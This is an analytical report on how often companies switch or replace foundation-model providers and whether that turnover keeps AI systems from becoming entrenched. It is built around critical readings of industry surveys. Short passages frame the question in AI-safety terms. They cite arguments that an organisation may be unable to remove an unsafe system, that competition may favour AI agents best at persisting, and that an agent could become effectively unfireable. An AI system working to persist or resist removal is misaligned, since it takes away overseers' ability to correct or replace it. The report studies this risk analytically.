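# How often enterprises switch foundation models, and whether switching prevents entrenchment

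## What counts as switching and what counts as entrenchment

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, that other companies build products and processes on. Most of those companies rent a model and pay for what they use rather than train their own, so in principle they can stop or rent from another seller. How often they do so matters to the sellers of models and their investors. It also bears on an argument in AI safety about whether ordinary commercial turnover keeps any one AI system from becoming too costly to remove. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because people use "switching" for several quite different events.

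### How a company buys access to a model

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the market as a supply chain. A provider, which the paper calls a "creator", develops a model. A host runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. Anthropic is both provider and host when a customer buys Claude from it directly, but Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure also sell access to Claude. Some customers go through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models from many hosts through one interface.

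Which firms can host a model depends on how the provider releases it. Only the provider and firms it has contracts with can sell access to a closed model. The provider of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so any firm with enough suitable chips can download them and sell access. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open models on OpenRouter with at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had one.

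The customer's software sends requests to a model and receives answers through an interface called an API. The host charges by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of one. Tokens the model writes usually cost more than tokens the customer sends, and text the customer sends repeatedly can qualify for a discount. The same researchers estimate that customers across OpenRouter in 2025 paid on average about $1 per million tokens sent and $2 to $4 per million received. At $1 and $3, summarising a 2,000-token letter in 500 tokens costs about a third of a cent. Unless a contract commits the customer to more, it can send the next letter to a different model.

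People use a model's API through an application, which their company may write itself or buy from a software firm that has bought API access. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) describes Harvey, a legal AI platform originally built only on OpenAI's models. In 2025 Harvey added models from Anthropic and Google, and it now divides tasks among all three. A law firm that subscribes to Harvey may therefore have changed its mix of models that year without deciding to.

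### Five events that people call switching

Imagine an insurer whose software sends claim letters to Claude Sonnet 4, through Anthropic's own API, and gets summaries back.

The insurer could upgrade, meaning move to a newer version from the same provider, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes every Claude model ID as a pinned snapshot, so software that names a version keeps getting that version for as long as Anthropic offers it. An upgrade can also happen without a decision. Microsoft's documentation for customers who use models on its cloud gives the example of a GPT-4o deployment on the August 2024 version. If the customer has chosen automatic updates, the deployment will "switch" to the November version when that becomes available.

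Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, used the word in the same way in July 2025. Its report, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), drew on a survey of over 150 technical leaders and described switching that takes only weeks. Its example was the release of Claude 4. Within a month, Claude 4 Sonnet had captured 45% of Anthropic's users, while Sonnet 3.5's share had dropped from 83% to 16%. All of this turnover was between Anthropic's own models.

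The insurer could also change host, keeping the same Claude model but buying it through Amazon or Google. The change to its software can be tiny. According to Anthropic, the model called claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 in its own API is called claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 on Google Cloud, and AWS's *Available models* lists identifiers for one of Amazon's Claude services that match Anthropic's exactly. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts charge almost the same for closed models, so price is seldom the reason to change. Speed and reliability vary more between hosts.

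Or the insurer could add a second provider, which economists call multi-homing. It would keep using Claude for the letters and buy access to Gemini for a new job, such as assessing photographs of damaged cars. Anthropic would keep its existing work, but might miss out on the new job.

In a partial move, the insurer sends its routine letters to a cheaper model from another provider and keeps Claude for the disputed ones. Anthropic loses revenue but keeps the customer. Outsiders can find this hard to distinguish from adding a provider, because the insurer's list of suppliers looks the same in both cases.

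Finally, the insurer could leave Anthropic altogether. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese provider of cheap open-weight models.

Only moving part of the work and leaving take existing work from one provider to another, so only these are provider switches.

| Event | What changes | Effect on the first provider | Who loses a customer |
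|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | The model version | Keeps the work | Nobody, though the old version loses a user |
| Change of host | The company running the model | Keeps the work, with payment through another firm | The old host |
| Adding a provider | The number of suppliers | Keeps its existing work | Nobody |
| Moving part of the work | The division of work between providers | Loses some work | Nobody |
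| Leaving | The provider | Loses all the work | The first provider |

Counting customers by their payments can make a change of host look like a change of model. Once the insurer pays Amazon instead of Anthropic, it no longer appears among the companies paying Anthropic, although all its requests still go to Claude.

### Market share and churn

Market share is a provider's portion of all use, or all spending, at one time. Churn is the portion of customers who stop paying a provider, or stop using a model, over some period. People often infer churn from market share, but the inference fails badly in a fast-growing market. For example, if demand rises from 1,000 units to 2,500 and all existing demand stays with its current providers, market shares can still change depending on which providers win the 1,500 new units.

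| | Units before | Units after | Change | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 500 | 675 | +175 | 50% | 27% |
| Provider B | 120 | 1,000 | +880 | 12% | 40% |
| All others | 380 | 825 | +445 | 38% | 33% |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,500 | +1,500 | 100% | 100% |

A grew by 35% but lost nearly half its market share, because the market grew by 150% and B won 880 of the 1,500 new units while A won 175. The market shares for A and B are those Costa gives for OpenAI and Anthropic in enterprise spending on language models in 2023 and 2025, taken from Menlo Ventures' surveys. Costa adds that the market grew so much that every provider's revenue rose.

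The same shares are just as consistent with a lot of switching. A provider's final total is its starting total, minus what it lost, plus what it gained. For A this means 675 = 500 − lost + gained, so its gains exceed its losses by 175. A could have lost nothing and gained 175 units, or lost 300 units to B and won 475 from new buyers. Either way, it would end up with 27%. Switching can also occur without changing shares. If A and B each lost 100 units to the other, 200 units would change hands and both shares would stay the same. Finding out which of these happened requires following the same customers over time.

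In Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate payments company, considers three explanations for Anthropic gaining paying businesses faster than OpenAI: OpenAI's customers are cancelling and moving to Anthropic, they are keeping OpenAI and buying Anthropic as well, or first-time buyers are choosing Anthropic. Only the first is a provider switch. Individual models can also grow without displacing others. Demirer and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular on OpenRouter without causing any immediate substitution from other models.

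Churn is a closer measure of switching, but it is not the same thing either. It includes customers who cancel because they have gone out of business or given up on AI, and it misses those who move nine-tenths of their work to a rival but keep a small account. A steady churn rate of 2% a month sounds low, but it comes to about 21.5% over a year. Counting customers also gives a two-person start-up the same weight as a bank, which counting tokens or dollars would not.

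### Entrenchment and the levels at which it could occur

An AI system is entrenched when it is so costly to remove that its users keep it even when they have good reason to replace it. A company replaces a system only if the benefit exceeds the cost. A satisfied customer stays because nothing better is available and the benefit of switching is small, whereas an entrenched customer stays because the cost exceeds even a large benefit. Neither customer leaves, so low churn alone does not establish entrenchment. The difference shows when there is a serious reason to leave, such as a security flaw or evidence that the system does not follow its instructions.

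Most of the switching cost, C, may have little to do with the model itself. Fideres' *The A.I. boom is following a familiar script* compares AI with the business software that SAP sells to large companies. A rival could supply the software, but not the years of customisation and staff training around it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about control over AI. An organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access it needs to stop a system, but be unable to stop it in practice because it has no workable alternative. The paper does not treat this as inevitable, since fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions all make it easier to do without the system.

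It also matters whether the thing that has become hard to remove is a single version or a model family, meaning the successive versions that a provider releases under one name. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, point to users who had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner and whose protests led OpenAI to reinstate that version. A company might be similarly tied to one version if it had certified a process on it. The insurer, on the other hand, might adopt every new Sonnet as it comes out and still be unable to leave the Sonnet family. Demirer and colleagues found that new Sonnet models draw their use mainly from older Sonnet models, which would happen if customers were unable to leave the family, but also if they simply liked Sonnet.

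Obstacles to switching providers include multi-year contracts, prepaid credits and data accumulated with the provider. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that providers use different formats for calls to outside tools, so switching requires building adapters, and that memory and document stores on a provider's servers are costly to export. The paper concludes that switching can become harder even as token prices fall.

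The remaining level is the software around the model. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) uses "harness" for everything between the model and the environment it acts on, including its memory, its tools, its standing instructions and the rules on what it may do without asking. The harness can greatly affect performance. In one comparison the paper cites, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 2% of 50 mobile-app programming tasks in a harness called OpenCode and 12% in one called Cursor. A company that gives up a harness may therefore lose abilities it had credited to the model. *Harness or Model?* (2026) adds that a provider's own harness ties the customer to that provider, while a neutral one is meant to let the customer change models, with some loss of capability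 and at a higher cost.

Narayanan and Kapur expect lock-in to develop mainly at this level and in finished products. They think changing the bare model costs very little. But they argue that an agent working alongside every team in a company gradually accumulates knowledge that nobody has written down, and unless its makers build in portability, it becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". They call this the most speculative part of their argument. If they are right, a company could change the model inside such an agent every few months and still be unable to remove the agent.

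### The view to be tested

The view in question is that competition and turnover prevent entrenchment because strong providers keep overtaking one another and customers can move or buy from several at once, so no single system stays in place long enough to become impossible to remove. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints an August 2025 statement in which Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that companies leapfrogging each other had so far kept any single entity from gaining control, though he acknowledged that this could change. *Contested Ground* (2025), a competition paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, says that businesses are engaging several providers at once, probably because they are wary of lock-in.

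Whether switching prevents entrenchment matters to people concerned about misaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from what their makers or users intended), because replacing such a system is one way to deal with it after someone discovers the problem. If switching does not prevent entrenchment, an organisation could know that its system is unsafe and keep running it anyway. Competition might make this more likely, since Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it could favour the agents best at persisting.

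## The Menlo Ventures surveys: large share shifts, few provider switches

Menlo Ventures has published five surveys of corporate AI buyers since 2023. It found that OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. Yet only 11% of the buyers it surveyed in mid-2025 said they had switched provider in the past year.

### Market shares from 2023 to 2026

| Survey | Respondents | OpenAI | Anthropic | What "share" measures |
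|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 453 executives in the US and Europe | 50% | 12% | Usage in one later report, spending in another |
| September–October 2024 | 600 IT decision-makers at US firms with 50 or more employees | 34% | 24% | "Market share", with no definition |
| June–July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and very large firms | 25% | 32% | Usage |
| November 2025 | 495 AI decision-makers at US firms | 27% | 40% | Estimated spending |
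| September 2026 | Nearly 400 decision-makers at US firms | 31% | 55% | API spending |

Google went from 7% in 2023 to 20% in mid-2025 and 21% late that year, then fell to 9% in 2026.

The respondents changed from one survey to the next. The text of Menlo Ventures' *2023: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2023) gives no shares for individual providers, and the starting point of 50% and 12% comes from its *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024), which covered firms with as few as 50 employees. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures surveyed enterprises with at least 5,000 employees and start-ups that had raised at least $5 million, but did not say how many of the 150 respondents came from each group. Start-ups that build AI products probably choose models differently from large banks, so part of any change between 2024 and 2025 may reflect the different respondents.

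The unit of measurement also changed between the two 2025 surveys. In both, respondents reported what portion of their AI workloads used each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company or application. In July Menlo presented the result as a share of usage and said that it was not a share of spending. In December, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) compared the same kind of answers with published financial results and presented estimated dollars. Both versions put OpenAI's 2023 figure at 50%, but the July press release, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (Menlo Ventures, 2025), calls this a share of usage, while the December report lists it beside shares of spending. Shares of usage and spending would rarely be identical, and Menlo does not explain how it got from one to the other.

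Share of usage and share of spending can differ widely. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-source models account for 19% of enterprise usage but only 4% of spending. The Chinese journalist 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that these models' share of US enterprise tokens rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Spending share fell because their average price dropped to about $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed models. A change in the unit of measurement may therefore explain part of Anthropic's rise from 32% to 40% in the second half of 2025, and all of OpenAI's small recovery from 25% to 27%.

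### What buyers said they had done

In the year to mid-2025, 66% of respondents upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider, 23% changed nothing and 11% switched providers. Menlo Ventures concluded that switching was relatively easy but "increasingly rare". The 11% figure supports "rare", but Menlo gives no earlier rate to show that switching has become less common.

Eleven per cent of 150 respondents is 16 or 17 people. If the sample were random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 17%, but Menlo does not say how it recruited respondents. Even at 17%, more than four in five would have stayed with their provider. But if every team had the same 11% chance of switching each year, 44% would switch at least once within five years.

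The three answers sum to 100%, so each respondent appears in only one category, and no category covers adding a provider. If the insurer from the previous section had upgraded its Claude model and also bought Gemini, it would presumably count as an upgrader. If it had moved half its claim letters to Gemini and kept the rest on Claude, it might have given any of the three answers, depending on the wording of Menlo's question, which the report does not reproduce. The 11% is probably best read as the rate at which teams changed their main provider, and the 66% could include partial moves.

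Menlo Ventures' evidence that upgrades happen fast is the rush to Claude 4 described in the previous section, but its numbers are a little odd. Sonnet 3.5 fell from 83% of Anthropic's users to 16%, a loss of 67 points, while Claude 4 Sonnet gained only 45 points in its first month. If the shares sum to 100%, other Claude models must have gained the remaining 22 points. One candidate is Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, three months before Claude 4. But if 83% of users were still on Sonnet 3.5 when Claude 4 came out, very few had adopted Sonnet 3.7 in those three months, which suggests slow upgrading. Menlo doesn't date the 83% figure, so it may instead come from before Sonnet 3.7's release, in which case the fall took more than a month. Either way, most of Anthropic's users changed models within a few months, without having to change providers.

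Only the 2024 survey gives percentages for why companies move. Organisations moving to a new model most often cited security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). Respondents could evidently give several reasons, and Menlo Ventures does not say how many of the 600 had moved at all. Even if all 600 answered, each figure would have a sampling error of about four points, which makes the ranking close to meaningless. The 2025 mid-year report claimed more firmly that companies switch for performance and not for price. It argued that when the price of a given model fell tenfold, builders moved to the best new model instead of staying on the old one and keeping the savings. This argument is mostly about upgrades, and it does not explain why 44% had named price a year earlier.

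The figure for security and safety matters most for entrenchment because it shows that some buyers with a serious reason to leave did move. Any buyers who had such a reason and stayed would be the entrenched ones, but the question did not cover them.

### How OpenAI's share could halve

Part of the conflict arises because the figures cover different periods. The 11% switching rate covers one year, while OpenAI's share took well over a year to halve. Most of that fall had happened by autumn 2024, when its share was 34%, and it lost another 9 points by the mid-2025 survey. If 11% of customers, all of average size, had moved everything from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI would have lost 11 points. Switching may therefore be enough to explain the later part of the fall, but only if nearly all the switchers left OpenAI, and Menlo does not report which providers they left.

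It is just as possible that hardly any customers left OpenAI. Menlo Ventures estimates that enterprise spending on model APIs grew from $3.5 billion in November 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025. If OpenAI had kept all its existing business and won none of the new, its share would have dropped from 34% to about 14%. It dropped only to 25%, which would mean that OpenAI's sales rose by roughly three-quarters and that it took almost a fifth of the growth. This estimate is rough because it treats shares of usage as shares of spending. Google's later decline looks similar. If API spending grew as fast between 2025 and 2026 as Menlo's figure for total spending on AI deployment, which rose 5.4-fold, Google's sales more than doubled while its share fell from 21% to 9%.

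Growth can come from first-time buyers or from existing buyers doing more. A first-time buyer's choice is not evidence about whether other companies can switch providers, so the mix matters. *Компании увеличили расходы на внедрение ИИ в 5,4 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, partly answers this for 2026. It reports that the share of companies using AI rose from 55% to 65%, while average spending per company rose almost fivefold. More adopters at the old level of spending would have raised the total by only 18%, so nearly all the growth came from higher spending per company. Menlo's averages do not show whether the heavy spenders were old or new customers, or whether the extra work went to the provider a company already had.

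Many companies had more than one provider to choose from. In 2023, 60% of Menlo's respondents used multiple models, and by 2024 organisations typically used three or more. In CNBC's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (2024), Menlo partner Tim Tully named this and the improvement in Claude as causes of OpenAI's decline that year. Menlo was counting models, though, so a company using three OpenAI models would qualify. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives better evidence of companies using several providers. It reproduces figures from the data company Yipit, whose panel covers about 1,000 mid-sized and large firms. Around 85% of them used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. A company using both could move work from one to the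 other and still tell a surveyor that it had not switched.

The software a company buys can also switch models for it, as Harvey does for law firms. Tully and colleagues attribute part of the success of Cursor, a coding tool, to letting developers use new models such as Claude Sonnet 3.5 from the day they came out.

Finally, a few customers are big enough to move the totals alone. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, and ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of it. That is about $550 million per customer, or more than 4% of the $12.5 billion that Menlo estimates all enterprises spent on model APIs that year. If one of these customers had moved all its spending to OpenAI,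 around four points of market share would have shifted from Anthropic to OpenAI, but a survey would have counted at most one more switcher. According to 程's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), some investors have guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that both offer models from several providers.

Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers has since eased a little. In the first nine months of 2026, its top five customers made up about a quarter of revenue, and none exceeded 10%. But spending is still heavily concentrated. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that 1% of businesses produce 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. In Menlo's 2026 survey, the average company spent 2.5 times what it had planned to spend on AI, while the median company spent only 1.2 times. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) attributes this gap to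 a small group of heavy users.

If the 150 respondents were even roughly typical, Menlo's data rule out the explanation that most companies changed their main provider in the year to mid-2025. The data cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations. To do that, Menlo would have to ask the same companies each year how they divide their work among providers, and compare each company's answers over time. It already asks how respondents divide their work, but does not describe following up with the same companies. It would also have to publish the weights it gives to large customers, because without them readers cannot tell whether a nine-point fall came from hundreds of companies or from two.

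### Menlo's stake in Anthropic

Menlo identifies Anthropic as one of its investments in each of these reports. *Menlo Ventures Sees IRR of 40%+ on Recent Funds* (Renbarger, 2026) found that the firm has put around $1 billion into Anthropic, ten times as much as into its second-biggest holding. The two companies also run a $100 million fund for AI start-ups together. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO is a win for venture* values Menlo's stake of about 1.66% at roughly $23 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital's playbook*, Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Menlo had published a report giving Anthropic 55% of the market 16 days earlier.

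Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, announced on the same day in July 2025 that Anthropic leads the market and that customers seldom leave their provider. Both claims favor its investment, though that does not make either false. Menlo had the most room to influence the market shares, because they depend on unpublished weights and, from late 2025, on its own estimates of private companies' sales. The 66/23/11 split appears to be a simple count of answers, so any bias would have to come from the choice of respondents or the wording. An unnamed outside research company ran the November 2025 survey, and the pollster Morning Consult ran the 2026 survey. Menlo names no outside firm for the mid-2025 survey.

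Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on Menlo's market shares. Forty per cent of Menlo's $12.5 billion total is $5 billion, but Reuters puts Anthropic's usage-based revenue for 2025 at about $3.8 billion, or 30%. That would place Anthropic barely ahead of OpenAI, at 27%. Menlo may have overestimated Anthropic by a third, or its December figures may reflect the pace of spending at the end of the year, which would have been far above the year's average because Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025. The filing does not show which explanation is right, and there is no equivalent figure for OpenAI's API sales.

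Andreessen Horowitz, which The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* identifies as an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and got nearly the reverse ranking. OpenAI had about 56% of spending on models, twice its share in Menlo's late-2025 survey. Each investor found a company it had invested in to be the leader. The difference in samples may explain much of this, since Menlo's included start-ups. But Andreessen Horowitz also found Anthropic gaining at OpenAI's expense, which it had no financial reason to want, and Ramp's payment records show a similar shift. The direction of the change seems reliable, but the size of Anthropic's lead in any given year is much less certain. None of these comparisons tests the 11% figure.

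## Surveys of executives in 2026: why their switching rates disagree

Only 11% of the buyers in Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey had switched provider in the past year. About six months later, in a poll for the software company Dataiku, 55% of chief information officers (CIOs) said they had switched models at least once. In other surveys from 2026, between a third and three-quarters of companies were trying to switch or thinking about it. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys measured different stages of switching: reviewing a supplier, planning to replace it, trying to replace it, and succeeding.

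### Large companies are adding providers

The survey that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published on 30 January 2026 contains no switching rate. An outside research firm questioned 100 executives of vice-president rank or above at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. The firm chose them from its own database, not at random, and a16z warns that the sample may lean towards companies that are further ahead with AI. 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in production (everyday use, not trials) and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both.

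The share of companies using or testing three or more model families rose to 81%, from 68% less than a year before. The main reason seems to be that different models suit different jobs. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the previous edition of the survey, put this ahead of avoiding lock-in.

The respondents also planned to keep buying from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, they expected its share of their spending on models to slip from 56% to 53% in 2026. Over the same year, they expected average spending on models to grow from about $7 million to $11.6 million. On these rough numbers, the average company intended to increase its spending on OpenAI by over 50%, from $3.9 million (56% of $7 million) to $6.1 million (53% of $11.6 million).

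Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, says that switching costs are rising and that this favours providers who got in early. It makes this argument in the 2025 edition, for which it surveyed 100 CIOs by 8 May 2025 and interviewed over two dozen buyers. A year earlier, most companies were designing their applications so that they could easily swap models. Wang and colleagues found that agents had made this harder, because a new model that behaves differently at one step of an agent's task can disrupt all the later steps. One executive, whose prompts were all tuned for OpenAI, said that changing models "can take a lot of engineering time". But the same companies had largely given up fine-tuning (training a model further on their own data), which made switching easier because prompts are easier to move to another provider than a fine-tuned model is.

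The 2026 edition adds little support for the claim. It points to OpenAI customers who still run older models, whereas 75% of Anthropic's customers had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production. But a16z says customers often keep OpenAI's older models because the models "work well enough", which means these customers are satisfied, though they may also be stuck. Slow upgrading is also weak evidence about switching providers, since a company that skips OpenAI's new models may still be able to leave OpenAI.

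### Confidence about switching, and the experience of it

*Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) describes Zapier's survey of 542 US executives and other decision-makers, which the polling firm Centiment ran from 30 January to 6 February 2026. All respondents worked at organisations paying for at least one AI vendor, so the survey left out companies that had given up on AI. Zapier sells software that connects a company's applications and lets it change the AI model inside a workflow, so it benefits when companies worry about depending on one vendor.

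One question was what would happen if the company's main AI vendor ended its services tomorrow. Only 6% said they could stop using it without interruption, and another 20% would lose efficiency but keep their core functions. For 47%, at least one key business function would stop working properly, and 27% relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. The last two groups make up the 74% in Zapier's headline. Yet 89% of the same respondents believed they could switch vendors within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day.

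Both answers can be true. A restaurant whose only food supplier closed overnight might have to shut the next day and still find another supplier within a week. The 74% figure shows how many companies would suffer if they lost their vendor without notice, but it is weak evidence of how many could replace it with a month to prepare.

Two-thirds of the respondents (66%) had already tried to migrate from one AI platform to another. Of these, 42% reported a smooth transition, while 58% said the migration had failed or had taken significantly more effort than they expected. Flanigan presents this as evidence that the 89% who thought they could switch within a month are overconfident. That may be right, but many of the people with bad experiences shared that confidence. Those with bad experiences make up 38% of all respondents, and only 11% of all respondents did not think they could switch within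 a month. So at least 27% had been through a failed or unexpectedly hard migration and still thought they could switch in that time. They may have learned from the attempt, the extra effort may have come to only a few days, or they may just be optimistic.

Zapier groups failed migrations with difficult ones, so its survey gives only a range for the share of respondents who completed a migration. Smooth migrations alone account for 28% of all respondents. If every migration in the combined group eventually succeeded, the share would approach 66%.

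IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* gives much gloomier estimates of how long a move would take. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries between February and April 2026, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. Of these executives, 71% said that switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, and 56% said that moving their core AI systems and applications to another vendor would take at least six months. IBM has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells mainframes and software for keeping control of AI systems.

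Six months and four weeks could both be realistic for different systems. A bank's fraud detection is much harder to move than a tool for drafting emails, and Zapier's question covered any AI vendor. The two surveys also agree more closely about past migrations than about hypothetical ones. Among IBM's respondents who had switched or tried to in the past two years, 75% found it difficult, compared with Zapier's 58%.

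Having several vendors does not necessarily make it easier to leave one. In Zapier's survey, 44% of companies used more than one to spread their risk. But when the IBM Institute for Business Value ranked companies' reasons for having several, organisational fragmentation came first and deliberately reducing risk came last. For example, if a company's London and Singapore offices each bought a different model, the company has two providers but may have nobody who can move work between them.

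### More than half of CIOs say they have switched models

Dataiku's 55% comes from a survey of 600 CIOs that the Harris Poll ran for the company between 11 December 2025 and 7 January 2026 (Dataiku, 2026). The CIOs all worked at firms with annual revenue of at least $500 million, in nine countries across North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia-Pacific. Dataiku sells companies a platform for building and managing AI, and advises them to keep their applications separate from any one model. Its investors include CapitalG, a fund owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

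Among the CIOs who had switched, the most common reason was to cut costs. Dataiku reports that they had "switched LLMs" (large language models) and takes the figure as proof that companies are moving between providers. But a CIO whose company replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, both OpenAI models, could truthfully have reported a switch. Dataiku's article also gives no period, so a switch in 2023 counts as much as one the week before the poll.

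Another result from the poll suggests that respondents may have understood "switching" loosely. Ninety-three per cent agreed that different models perform better for different uses and that this requires continual evaluation and switching. A company that always sends its coding to Claude and its customer emails to Gemini could agree with that statement without ever having moved work from one to the other.

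The poll does offer weak evidence of entrenchment. Seventy-four per cent of the CIOs regretted at least one major AI vendor or platform choice from the past 18 months. Since only 55% had ever switched models, at least 19% regretted a choice and had never switched models. Some of them may be the buyers missing from Menlo's data, who had a good reason to leave and stayed. But the purchase they regretted could have been a data platform or a chatbot, and they may have replaced it since. According to Dataiku, 40% of CIOs also said that vendor lock-in or changes in LLM prices were having a major or devastating impact on their AI budget. That figure is even harder to use, because it combines companies that cannot leave with companies whose bills went up.

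### Reviewing suppliers and planning to replace them

The venture capital firm Madrona invests in AI start-ups and wrote *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami, August 2026) as advice to their founders. The report presents a May 2026 survey of 150 people at director level or above at North American and European companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Madrona asked them how often their organisations re-evaluate their AI tools.

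Fourteen per cent held reviews monthly, 21% quarterly, 13% every six months and 19% annually, while 5% waited for a multi-year contract to end. The remaining 29% answered "rolling / ad hoc". Madrona's prominent figure of 77% includes this last group, although ad hoc reviews might happen weekly or hardly ever. The same report also gives a safer figure of 47%, which counts only reviews held at least every six months.

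Frequent reviews do not establish Fu and colleagues' further claim that switching costs are lower in AI than in traditional business software. A review may be just a meeting, and a company might hold one to negotiate a discount or decide which new features to turn on. If 100 companies reviewed as often as Madrona's, they would hold nearly 300 scheduled reviews a year, 168 of them by the 14 companies that review monthly. If 11 of the 100 changed provider, as in Menlo's survey, about one review in 27 would lead to a change. Even if 55 switched every year, more than four in five reviews would end with the company keeping its provider.

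Plans are somewhat closer to action, but respondents seem to make them freely. Morning Consult, which also ran Menlo's 2026 survey, polled US decision-makers in July 2026 for *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Of the 500 at companies with 5,000 or more employees, 36% said their company was very or somewhat likely to replace a main AI platform within 12 months, compared with 49% at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees. In both groups, fewer respondents expected this than any other action listed. At the largest companies, 56% expected to approve more platforms and 47% expected to cut down to fewer, so some respondents must have expected both.

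The largest companies' actual changes were more modest. Over the previous year, 44% had added at least one platform, 5% had reduced the number they used, 21% had made more use of their existing platforms and 20% had made no meaningful change. If each respondent could choose only one answer, the remaining 10% or so covers everything else, including replacing one platform with another. Some companies that added a platform may also have dropped one, so the share that replaced a platform could be higher, but it would have to be much higher to reach 36%.

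Morning Consult's respondents also had different motives from Dataiku's. Among the largest companies that had changed their set-up, 49% named better quality or performance as a major reason and only 22% named lower cost. The "platforms" in Morning Consult's survey are mostly products for employees, such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise. Companies often pay for these per user, whereas moving a busy application billed per token to a cheaper model can save a lot. This may be why Dataiku's CIOs cared more about price.

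### From 11% a year to 55% ever

| Survey | What it measures | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues (Madrona) | Reviewing AI tools | 47%, or 77% with ad hoc reviews | At least every six months |
| Morning Consult | Intending to replace a main platform | 36% of the largest firms | Next 12 months |
| Flanigan (Zapier) | Attempting to migrate between platforms | 66% | Ever |
| Flanigan (Zapier) | Completing a migration | Between 28% and 66% | Ever |
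| Dataiku | Completing a switch of model | 55% | Ever |
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Completing a switch of provider | 11% | Past year |
| a16z | Use and spending, with no measure of switching | 81% use or test three or more model families | Early 2026 |

Dataiku and Menlo both asked about completed switches, so their disagreement is the one that needs explaining. The obvious difference is the period they asked about. If a company has the same chance *p* of switching every year, whatever it did the year before, its chance of switching at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Most companies began buying this kind of AI when ChatGPT was released, about three years before Dataiku's poll. At 11% a year, the share that had switched by the time of the poll would be 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. Reaching 55% in three years would require an annual rate of about 23%, since 0.77³ is roughly 0.45.

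So the longer period explains less than half of the gap between 11% and 55%. Menlo's small sample explains some but not all of the rest. Even at 17% a year, near the top of the plausible range for Menlo's figure, only 43% would have switched after three years.

Dropping the assumption of independence doesn't reconcile the surveys either. If an average of 11% of companies switched each year for three years, the share that had ever switched would be between 11%, if the same companies switched every year, and 33%, if no company switched twice. Either the rate was higher in other years, or Dataiku's CIOs were counting something that Menlo's respondents were not.

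The switching rate may have been higher in the early years. Companies could have reached 55% by switching at 29% a year for two years and then at 11%. That would fit Menlo's description of switching as increasingly rare, and OpenAI's share fell fastest in the early period. But no survey measured the switching rate in those years.

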